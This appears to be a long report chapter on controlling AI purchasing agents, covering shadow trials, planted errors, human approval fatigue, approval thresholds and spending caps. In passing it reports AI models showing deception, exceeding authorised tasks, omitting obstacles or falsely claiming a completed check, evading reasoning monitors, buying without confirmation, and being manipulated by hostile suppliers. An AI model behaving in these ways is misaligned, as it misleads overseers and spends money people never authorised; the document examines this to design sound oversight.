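A more capable model is not always better at staying within its authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. It is partly reassuring that OpenAI's tests caught the problem before any customer had the model, but a company whose agent updates automatically relies on the developer's tests working every time.

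OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so a purchasing agent might benefit from similar instructions.

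For a regulated company, an omission like that can be worse than a bad purchase. Suppose the delivery record for the pipette tips is missing, but the agent pays the invoice anyway and reports that it completed the three-way match. The company may have lost nothing, but its audit trail now contains a false statement about a control. Comparing the agent's reports with the logs of which records it opened would catch this.

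Reading the model's own reasoning is a less dependable check. OpenAI's safety report, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Splitting a purchase among several agents can also add risk. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied software and consulting tasks, where teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. They attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

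Purchasing might well have the same problem, although the study did not test it. An ordering agent could leave an odd quantity for the payment agent to question, while the payment agent assumes that the ordering agent has checked it. Segregation of duties still makes sense, but the company should assign each check to a particular agent and test the agents together, because good results for each one separately would not be enough.

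### Real purchases that went wrong

Few mistaken purchases by agents are public, and the documented ones are small. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him. Operator was supposed to get confirmation before a purchase, but this safeguard depended on the agent itself pausing to ask. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had fallen short.

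Later that year Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of their AI shopkeeper in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away nearly all its stock. It also bought a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, and a live fish. The experiment lost hundreds of dollars. The agent treated customers' arguments as good reasons to spend, so nobody had to break into a system.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents make mistakes, because all of them involved 2025 models and journalists or staff were often trying to make the agent fail. A bank whose agent overpays for laptops also has little reason to disclose it. The public record therefore probably overstates how often agents do absurd things and understates how often they make ordinary errors, such as paying 5% too much for months.

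### A trial before the agent can spend

The laboratory company can start with *shadow running*. For eight weeks, the agent receives the same requests, stock data and quotes as the human buyers and prepares each order and payment, but cannot send them. At 20,000 orders a year, this covers about 3,000 orders. The company has to reset the agent's records to the real stock every day, or the agent will keep ordering tips because its earlier orders never arrived.

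When the agent and the buyer disagree, a third person should judge the two orders without knowing who chose each one. The buyer will sometimes be wrong, and the agent only has to be compared with what people actually do. If they disagree on a tenth of 3,000 orders and each judgement takes ten minutes, the work costs about £2,400 at £48 an hour. The company should also check a sample of the orders on which they agree, since both may have relied on an outdated stock record.

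Eight weeks of ordinary orders may contain few serious problems, so somebody outside the project should plant some. Examples include an invoice for 40 boxes when 36 arrived, a second copy of an invoice already paid, a request for a retired analyser, a missing delivery record, and an urgent need that the agent can't meet within its limit. The agent gets one score for avoiding the bad purchase and another for telling someone about the problem. The buyers should face the same errors. Accounts payable should have a separate list of the planted errors so it can remove them before any money is paid out.

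Planted errors have to look like normal work, given how Fable 5.2 reacted when it suspected a test. Somebody also has to reply when the agent reports a problem. In Andon Labs' competitive runs, every message to management got the same automatic reply, which gave the models little reason to keep reporting problems.

Organisations should test hostile cases in a copy of the purchasing system that has no connection to the bank. Authorised testers play dishonest suppliers and try to influence the agent through catalogues, emails and invoices. They should run each purchase several times with the hostile material and several times without it. They should also be free to invent new approaches, as Anthropic's staff did, because an agent that passes a fixed list of tests may still fail when someone tries a different trick.

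Ordinary orders and hostile cases need separate scores. Suppose the agent gets all 3,000 ordinary orders right but fails 20 of 100 hostile cases. Its combined success rate is 99.4%, even though one attack in five works and a real attacker who finds a working attack will use it again.

The company should set its pass marks before it sees any results. These might be reasonable:

| Part of the trial | Cases | Pass mark |
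|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | About 3,000 | Loses no more per £1 million than the buyers do |
| Planted errors | 200 | Avoids at least as many as the buyers, and reports every problem it can't resolve |
| Hostile cases | 100, each run ten times | Never pays a wrong account or exceeds a limit |

Shadow running can't test negotiation, because no supplier receives the agent's emails. An agent that passes the shadow run could next buy returnable goods from a few suppliers on a small budget, with a person approving each order and checking the emails for false claims.

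All these results apply to one model with one set of instructions and tools. News outlets reported Andon Labs' findings on Opus 5 in early August 2026, and by late September Andon Labs had tested Opus 5.5, which behaved differently. The vendor may therefore have switched to another model before a trial of several months ends. The company should get a contractual right to keep using the version it tested, and repeat at least the planted and hostile cases before it accepts a new version.

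## Checking whether human approvers catch the agent's errors

A trial of the agent can't show whether the laboratory company's managers would have stopped 40 bad orders a year. A manager who approves every order without reading it stops no bad orders, but each approval still costs the company £4, and the approval records make the control appear to work.

### How approvers stop checking

The idea of automation bias comes from research on older automated systems, such as those used in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using these systems overlooked problems the systems hadn't flagged and acted on wrong advice from them. In purchasing, a manager might not notice that a delivery record is missing because the agent didn't mention it, or might approve a mistaken order for 400 boxes of pipette tips because the agent recommended it.

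*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention caused by too many approval requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust in the agent.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. A buyer who hasn't compared quotes for a year may no longer recognise a bad price. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Evolution AI, which sells document-processing software, quotes the safety report's example of doctors whose tumour detection rate during colonoscopies fell by about 6 percentage points after several months working with AI.

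A company can look for all three problems in its approval records, although each pattern may have an innocent explanation.

| Problem | What the records may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Almost no rejections, even among orders that the company later returned | Those orders looked right at the time |
| Approval fatigue | Fewer seconds per decision and fewer rejections as the day goes on, or 40 approvals in two minutes at 5pm | The approver saves easy orders for last |
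| Loss of skill | Slower decisions and more mistakes on days when the agent is unavailable | New staff, or harder orders |

The rejection rate is especially easy to misread. If managers reject 1% of orders, the agent may be excellent, or nobody may be reading.

### What happens when people review AI output

The most direct test of human approvers comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that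 appeared after 50 or more requests, though part of that drop may be because the testers who click fastest see the most requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making the check the default, and the comparison doesn't show how often the check would block a harmless command. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which probably matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own jobs. A clerk who would have to explain a forged £13,000 invoice may well check more carefully than a paid tester.

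However, accountants still rely on the software when doing their own work. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied AI-based bookkeeping at 79 small and midsize firms. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even on uncertain transactions. According to Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept output that it had flagged as uncertain. A company that gives approvals to its most junior staff to save money may lose much of the protection that human approval provides.

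In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check whether an AI had correctly extracted figures from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task similar to checking an invoice. The safety report says participants were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort. A purchasing system discourages corrections in the same way if approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written explanation.

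Expertise helps human approvers catch errors, but not enough for an organisation to rely on it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%.

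*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a milder result for pathology experts, who made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. The 7% covers all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results. The result still suggests that forming a view first offers some protection against the AI's errors.

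Organisations can't tell whether approvers catch errors just by asking them how carefully they check. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave let people consult a chatbot designed to give some wrong answers. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

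### Sixty-three seconds a request

Suppose a bank's agents send 2,000 purchase requests a day to five reviewers who each work seven hours. The reviewers have 35 hours in total, which leaves 63 seconds for each request.

If everything is on one screen, a reviewer can use that time to read the supplier, item, quantity and price, and compare them with the previous order. That should be enough to notice an order for 400 boxes instead of the usual 40. The time is too short to read a contract, compare three quotes or phone a branch to ask whether it still has the machine the parts are for. It also doesn't allow for breaks or following up on problems. If 100 of the requests need ten minutes each, the other 1,900 get about 35 seconds each.

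Professional invoice reviewers take much longer. In a test reported in *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and billing staff spent an average of 195 to 317 seconds on each law firm invoice, depending on their experience. Even at 195 seconds each, the bank's five reviewers would finish only about 650 requests a day.

Even with the extra time, the invoice reviewers scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on whether to approve or dispute an invoice, where 1 means full agreement with an expert panel. The best AI models scored 0.92. Whitehouse and colleagues work for Onit, which sells software for managing legal spending, and they tested only 50 invoices. Reviewing legal bills also takes more judgement than reviewing orders for pipette tips, and the reviewers lacked the background they would normally have.

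*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines how staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review requests for default judgments in debt cases. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask to win by default. Court staff first have to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages, and they spend about four minutes on it. Of 188 approved cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. In a sample of 92 requests, six had a defect of the kind the researchers checked for, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on those grounds.

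Worledge and colleagues then gave law students a checklist and up to ten minutes a case. Without AI help, the students rejected seriously defective cases 8 times out of 11, so the court's record doesn't prove that people can't do the task. But they also wrongly failed 18% of the cases that were sound on those points. At that rate, the bank's reviewers would hold up more than 350 good purchases a day.

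If reviewers spent five minutes on each request, as the laboratory company assumed its managers would, the work would take 24 reviewers instead of five. Checking can use up the time the agent saves. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

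Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks such problems undermine the policy of requiring human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the checking these policies require. He also argued that the requirement does harm by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, present the human reviewer as the safeguard, and avoid responsibility when the reviewer misses something. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says part of the problem is that overseers have many cases and "a tight schedule".

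The bank with five reviewers fits this description. It could truthfully tell its regulator that a person approves every purchase. Without reviewers, someone would probably have asked whether the agent was reliable enough to buy things unsupervised. The 63-second approval means that nobody has to ask.

Defenders of human approval reply that, besides catching errors, it puts a person's name on each purchase. How useful this is for assigning responsibility depends on the person's position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a condition that philosophers first proposed for autonomous weapons: a system's actions must be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who has a minute to approve a purchase barely meets this condition. The executive who decided that five reviewers were enough meets it much better, and may have to answer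 for that decision under the UK's rules for senior managers.

Approval may also deter misuse, because an employee who wants to buy a games console through the company's agent must expect a colleague to see the request. But this works only if people believe somebody reads the requests. The US postmaster charged dating subscriptions to his government card even though his statements were approved every month.

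The most persuasive reply is that oversight can work when an organisation designs it properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts that the evidence is mixed and says overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions. The bank's reviewers can change the outcome but lack access to the relevant facts. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article therefore calls for mandatory tests of whether oversight works.

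Green's position is closer to this than it first appears, because he wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm, and he wants public review of the decision. His pessimism about human oversight seems right for approval gates that nobody has tested, which are probably most of them. Judging by the Los Angeles students, he is too pessimistic about people who have enough time and know what to look for.

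### Asking less often and showing more

The simplest remedy is to send reviewers fewer requests. If software clears 1,600 of the bank's 2,000 requests against fixed rules, the same five reviewers have just over five minutes for each of the remaining 400. The gain depends on whether the rules leave the bad purchases among those 400.

People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of the rejected plans presumably contained no error and the user just preferred a different approach, but someone who rejects a plan has probably read it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving a whole plan as one way to reduce fatigue. A laboratory manager could approve a month's list of consumables in one sitting instead of 40 separate orders, if software then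 restricts the agent to that list.

When approval requests become a nuisance, people switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the request was approved automatically, and in 31 it did not make clear what the action would do.

People who turn approvals off may still watch what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in. That approach suits coding, where a programmer can often undo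 a mistake, better than purchasing, where the supplier may have accepted the order before anyone interrupts.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) demonstrates this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs of nine financial figures each. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors without any lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment didn't involve people, but a person can't tell from a plausible figure alone that it is wrong either. An approval screen should therefore show the stock count, the contract price and the last few orders beside the agent's proposal, all taken directly from the company's systems.

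### Measuring what an approver catches

The *detection rate* is the share of bad requests that an approver stops. A company can't calculate it from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many bad requests there were, but it can plant some and count how many are stopped. If each of the bank's reviewers sees one planted error a day among 400 requests, the team will have seen 250 planted errors after ten weeks.

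| Planted errors | Caught | Detection rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one reviewer) | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 200 (most of the team's total) | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The range for one reviewer is too wide to rank staff by, but the company could use it to spot someone who reads nothing. The company should report each kind of error separately, since a reviewer who notices every inflated quantity may miss every changed bank account. Accounts payable again needs a list of the planted requests so it can stop any that get approved. Reviewers should know that some requests contain planted errors, but not which ones.

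Planting errors may improve the checking as well as measure it, if reviewers learn their results immediately. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the share of faulty AI advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted most of it. Encouragement also seems to help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

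A company shouldn't reward approvers just for rejecting orders. Gies College of Business (2026) describes auditors who discounted good AI-supported advice because it threatened their sense of their own skills. Counting the orders approvers wrongly reject, as well as the errors they miss, would guard against this.

### Adding a second reader

Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment, which makes fraud harder. Whether it also catches more honest mistakes is less certain, and none of the experiments above tests this. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and work independently, together they catch 84%. If the second trusts the first, they still catch 60%. Reading every request twice would also cut the bank's time per reading from 63 seconds to about 31. It makes more sense to require a second approval only for a few large purchases, and to hide the first decision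 from the second approver.

A second AI can read each request first and point the person to possible problems. Worledge and colleagues tested this with their 66 law students. Half of them saw an AI's recommendation for each requirement, with quotations from the file that they could check. These students were about 26% faster and 5 percentage points more accurate than the others, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The improvement was largest where the amount requested didn't match the original claim, a check much like comparing an invoice with an order. Students with the AI caught 17 of 18 of these mismatches, against 11 of 18 without it.

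People still have to review some of the requests that the AI passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary review also continued. When the AI flagged all of the errors it could detect, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some kinds of error.

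An AI reader may also share blind spots with the agent it checks, which Anthropic suspected had happened with its shopkeeper agent and that agent's manager. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through a range of AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Their findings overlapped only partly, which supports using a model from a different developer as the first reader. But all seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. For purchases, ordinary software can catch some omissions by blocking any invoice that has no delivery record.

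A human approver can become careless when a good AI reader checks the requests first. ICAEW's *AI and ethics could finance become too reliant on AI* cites research by Dell'Acqua, who found that higher-quality AI can lead people to put in less effort and "fall asleep at the wheel". The bank should therefore plant some of its test errors among the requests that the AI reader has marked as safe.

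## Choosing which purchases need a person's approval

If the bank's five reviewers spend five minutes on each request, they can check 420 of the 2,000 that arrive each day, and the other 1,580 have to go through without review. The obvious way to choose which requests to review is by size, because a mistake on a large order usually costs more. Where to put the cut-off depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them the reviewers catch.

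### The break-even rule

Approval pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

p × s × V × d > c + w

On the left, p is the chance that the agent has made an error, s is the share of the purchase's value that the bank loses if there is an error, V is the value of the purchase, and d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error. On the right, c is the cost of the review and w is the cost of the delay.

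Suppose a US bank's agent gets 1% of purchases wrong. The bank loses half the value of each bad purchase, because it can return or resell some of the goods. Reviewers catch 60% of errors, each review costs $6 (five minutes at $72 an hour) and delay costs nothing. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = $0.003 per dollar of purchase value. On a $2,000 purchase, this equals the $6 cost of the review, so the bank should require approval only for purchases above $2,000.

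| What changes | Approval pays above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 |
| The agent gets 0.2% of purchases wrong, not 1% | $10,000 |
| Reviewers catch 20% of errors, not 60% | $6,000 |
| Waiting costs $9 a purchase on average | $5,000 |
| The bank recovers nothing from a bad purchase | $1,000 |

Reviewers also stop some good purchases by mistake. If they stop one good purchase in 20, and each mistake costs $40 to sort out, reviews cost about $2 more on average and the threshold rises to about $2,700.

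The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming applied this reasoning to factories in 1986. He compared the cost of inspecting one part with the cost of letting a defective one through, and concluded that a factory should inspect either every part or none, depending on the defect rate (Baudin, 2017). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the output is right, r is the chance that an error remains after review, and L is the loss from an error. Replacing q with 1 − p, r with p(1 − d) and L with s × V gives the bank's rule without the delay. Lonkar offers no measurements, so a company has to supply its own.

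One exception to "every part or none" is when one error can cause others. For example, an agent that records a delivery wrongly may use the wrong stock count when it reorders the next day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this and finds that some review can then be worthwhile even if the harm from a single action is less than the cost of checking it. In its example of a low-stakes agent, where the harm is about a third of the review cost, the cheapest arrangement is to review 22% of actions.

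Small changes in the estimates can change whether a purchase needs approval. A $3,000 purchase needs it if the error rate is 0.7%, but not if it is 0.6%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar abrupt switches in a mathematical model of workers who decide whether to delegate a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The bank is unlikely to know its error rate to a tenth of a percentage point, so it makes sense to set the limit using the highest rate consistent with its evidence.

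### When reviewers miss most errors

Worse reviewers justify a higher limit because they prevent less loss for the same cost. Without review, the bank loses an average of $20 on a $4,000 purchase. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors reduce this to $8, or $14 including the $6 cost of the review. If they catch only 20%, the loss is $16 and the total is $22, so the bank would do better to skip the review.

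But a low detection rate is a reason to improve the review, not to trust the agent more, because the agent is no more reliable than before. The bank still loses $20 on each such purchase, $6 more than it would with good reviewers. If reviewers caught nothing, the rule would never favour requiring approval, and the bank would let the agent buy a $5 million data centre on its own.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, simulated a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time. Accounting for the reviewer's errors when choosing which cases to review led to fewer reviews and cut the total cost by about a fifth. Accuracy was still only 84.2%, compared with 92.7% without any review.

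The bank can improve the review by giving people more time and independent information. It can also tighten the limits so that less depends on the reviewer, for example by having software reject any price more than 5% above the contract price. If it can do neither, the agent shouldn't make those purchases.

It also helps to work out how good the reviewers have to be. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the lowest review quality at which an agent and its reviewers together still meet a reliability target. In the bank's case, reviewing a $4,000 purchase is worth its cost only if reviewers catch more than 30% of errors. The bank can compare that threshold with the share of planted errors its reviewers caught.

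Sending people more requests can lower that rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more human review can make a policy less safe because reviewers tire, and that companies should treat reviewers' attention as a limited resource. Suppose 420 of the bank's daily requests average $5,000 and the other 1,580 average $300. Reviewers who check only the larger requests and catch 60% of errors prevent $6,300 of losses a day. If they check all 2,000 at about a minute each and catch 20%, they prevent about $2,600. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company can add reviewers or pause its less important agents.

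Organisations can also use an agent's stated confidence, as well as a purchase's value, to choose what a person reviews. Chatrath and colleagues tested this approach with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a 76% target, one needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The calculation assumes a level of human performance that the researchers did not measure. Still, a bank could use stated confidence to catch risky purchases below its value limit for approval. If the agent is wrong on 5% of the orders it marks as doubtful, having a person approve them is worth the cost for orders above $400.

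### Purchases that need a different rule

The rule assumes that the loss is some share of the price. But a $200 payment to a supplier under US sanctions can bring a penalty many times that amount, even if the bank didn't know about the sanctions. Software should block such a payment, and an ordinary approver should not be able to release it.

Irreversible purchases need care for a similar reason. If the bank can't recover any of the money, s is 1 and the threshold falls to $1,000. If the wrong goods cause further damage, s can be greater than 1. The bank also has to count the whole commitment. A photocopier lease at $150 a month for five years is a $9,000 purchase, although an agent may count only the first $150.

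With a new supplier, the bank has no history from which to estimate p. According to Baudin, factories accept deliveries from trusted suppliers without inspection, but inspect every unit if the item is new or they don't trust the supplier, until the situation improves. A bank can similarly have people approve a new supplier's first orders, whatever their value.

A person also needs to approve every change to a supplier's bank details. If a fraudster persuades the agent to change the account number of a supplier that bills $300 a week, and nobody notices for 13 weeks, the bank loses $3,900. Before the change takes effect, someone should call the supplier on the phone number already on file, not the one in the message requesting the change.

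The approval limit should apply to the total of related orders, to catch purchases split into orders that each fall below it. An agent that reorders every morning can split a purchase this way without trying to evade the limit.

### One fault, many purchases

The break-even rule treats each error as a separate event, but a single fault can cause many wrong orders. Suppose a bank raises its approval limit to $10,000 because its agent has been so reliable, and a software fault then makes the agent order the same $5,000 printer 40 times an hour. No one has to approve these orders, so if staff take three hours to notice, the agent will have placed 120 of them and exposed the bank to a loss of $600,000.

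A *cumulative limit* caps the total that an agent can commit over a period. With a cap of $50,000 a day, the agent has to stop after buying ten printers, which takes 15 minutes. The loss can't exceed $50,000 that day, however long staff take to notice. Faster detection alone would help less, because the agent could commit $100,000 at that rate even if staff noticed within half an hour.

The cap has to count orders when the agent places them, since the invoices may arrive weeks later. It also shouldn't reset automatically overnight, or the same fault could cost another $50,000 the next day. A person should find out why the agent reached the cap before letting it buy anything else. Randall reports that Bain recommends registering each agent with a named owner and a budget before deployment, which would also settle who has to investigate.

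A sensible daily cap is higher than the agent's spending on its busiest ordinary day and lower than the largest loss the bank is willing to bear. If the agent has never legitimately spent more than $30,000 in a day, a cap of $50,000 leaves some room. If normal spending is more than the bank could afford to lose, the bank can set smaller caps by supplier, category or hour. A daily cap of $10,000 per supplier limits how much one dishonest seller can take. The bank also needs a cap across all its agents, because ten agents that run on the same model may fail together, and with a cap of $50,000 each they could lose $500,000 in a day.

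### How many clean purchases justify a higher limit

If the agent gets each purchase wrong with probability p, and the purchases are independent, the chance of no errors in n purchases is (1 − p)^n. If no errors were observed, setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p, which is approximately 3/n. For 299 purchases without an error, the bound is 1%, because an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of making no errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

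The bound can go straight into the break-even rule. The limits below keep the bank's other assumptions.

| Purchases with no errors | Error rate this supports | Approval limit |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Under 5% | $400 |
| 299 | Under 1% | $2,000 |
| 1,497 | Under 0.2% | $10,000 |
| 2,995 | Under 0.1% | $20,000 |

Taneja and Weber (2026) note in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten good purchases, which might persuade a busy manager, are consistent with an error rate of up to 25.9%. A company can decide beforehand to allow for one error, but it then needs 473 purchases instead of 299 to support a claim that the error rate is under 1%.

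These figures assume that somebody would have found any errors. If the only evidence is that reviewers raised no objection, the bank needs 498 purchases if they catch 60% of errors and 1,497 if they catch 20%. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells controls for AI agents, acknowledge that a clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer, and that approval records alone can't separate the reviewer's performance from the agent's. Thoroughly checking a random sample of purchases against the contract and the written need gives better evidence.

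The purchases also have to be reasonably independent. Lonkar warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, and Chatrath and colleagues make the same point about cases from one customer or account. Correctly ordering paper from one supplier 299 times shows very little about how an agent buys laptops. Similarly, 299 purchases of $200 don't support a limit of $2,000 unless the larger purchases are similar in other respects.

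Some kinds of purchase are too rare to provide enough evidence that an agent handles them reliably. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company, with about 1.6 million recorded events. They grouped steps by the situation and what happened next, including factors such as the value and whether a person or a system acted. More than 12% of steps belonged to groups with fewer than 1,000 examples. Even with no errors, a group that small could not show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

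A model update invalidates the calculation because the clean record comes from a different system. The new version may be better on average and still fail on orders that the old one handled correctly. The bank should return to a lower limit until it has new evidence, some of which can come from another shadow run.

The formula also fails against hostile sellers, because it treats purchases as random draws and a dishonest seller will reuse any text that fools the agent. A record of 2,995 purchases from honest sellers is almost no evidence of how the agent handles dishonest ones. Kaur requires test inputs to represent actual use and shows how much more a well-designed attack can reveal. In one illustration, an attack works on 90% of attempts against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one. A single failed attempt is then as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary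 tests for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials.

Even a low error rate can mean many errors. At 0.1%, two of the bank's 2,000 daily purchases would be bad on average. The bank therefore needs to decide how much it is willing to lose in a quarter, as well as how reliable each purchase has to be.

### Five classes of purchase

The bank could combine these rules as follows. The first two classes are for an agent that has already passed a trial with enough clean purchases to justify its starting limit.

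| Purchase | What the agent may buy alone at first | Review | When to raise the limit | When to withdraw autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat orders of returnable goods at contract prices | $2,000 each, $50,000 a day | Random checks afterwards; approval above the limit | $10,000 each after 1,497 clean purchases | Three errors in a quarterly sample, or a new model |
| One-off returnable goods from approved suppliers | $400 each, $5,000 a day | Random checks afterwards; approval above the limit | $2,000 each after 299 clean purchases from a range of suppliers | Three errors in a quarterly sample, or a new model |
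| Leases, services and goods the bank can't return | Nothing | A person approves the whole commitment | $1,000 each after 299 clean purchases | Any commitment the agent failed to disclose, or a new model |
| First orders from new suppliers, and changed bank details | Nothing | A person verifies the supplier independently | Never, though a verified supplier can later move to another class | Not applicable |
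| Purchases that the law restricts or the bank's operations depend on | Nothing | A named senior person decides; software blocks banned suppliers | Never | Not applicable |

The random checks provide evidence that the agent is still reliable after people stop approving its orders. A quarterly sample of 299 purchases in a class means checking about five each working day, which takes about 25 minutes at five minutes each. The sample has to include small purchases, because a fault may begin with them.

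Withdrawing autonomy after a single error would be too strict for a sample of this size. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 299 purchases, but only about a 2% chance of making three or more. If its error rate had risen to 2%, the chance of three or more would be about 94%. Some errors should still stop the agent immediately, such as a payment to the wrong account or a false report that it had checked a delivery.

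The bank also needs another way to handle purchases when it withdraws the agent's autonomy. If 1,400 routine orders a day suddenly require approval, five reviewers will approve most of them without checking them carefully. The bank could instead go back to the previous model, or have the agent postpone purchases that aren't urgent.

### How published schemes draw the line

Most published schemes sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether someone can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks some actions, allows others and sends everything else to a person. The last rule is a good default for the bank too, because a purchase that fits none of the bank's classes would then reach a reviewer.

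It is hard to decide which purchases count as reversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent ask a person when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. But it also lists purchases among the irreversible actions that need explicit confirmation, which would make the spending limit largely redundant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reserves "external" actions for human review, and almost every order goes to an outside supplier. Taken literally, both would rule out unsupervised purchasing. A company can avoid this by recording what each supplier will take back, and by when.

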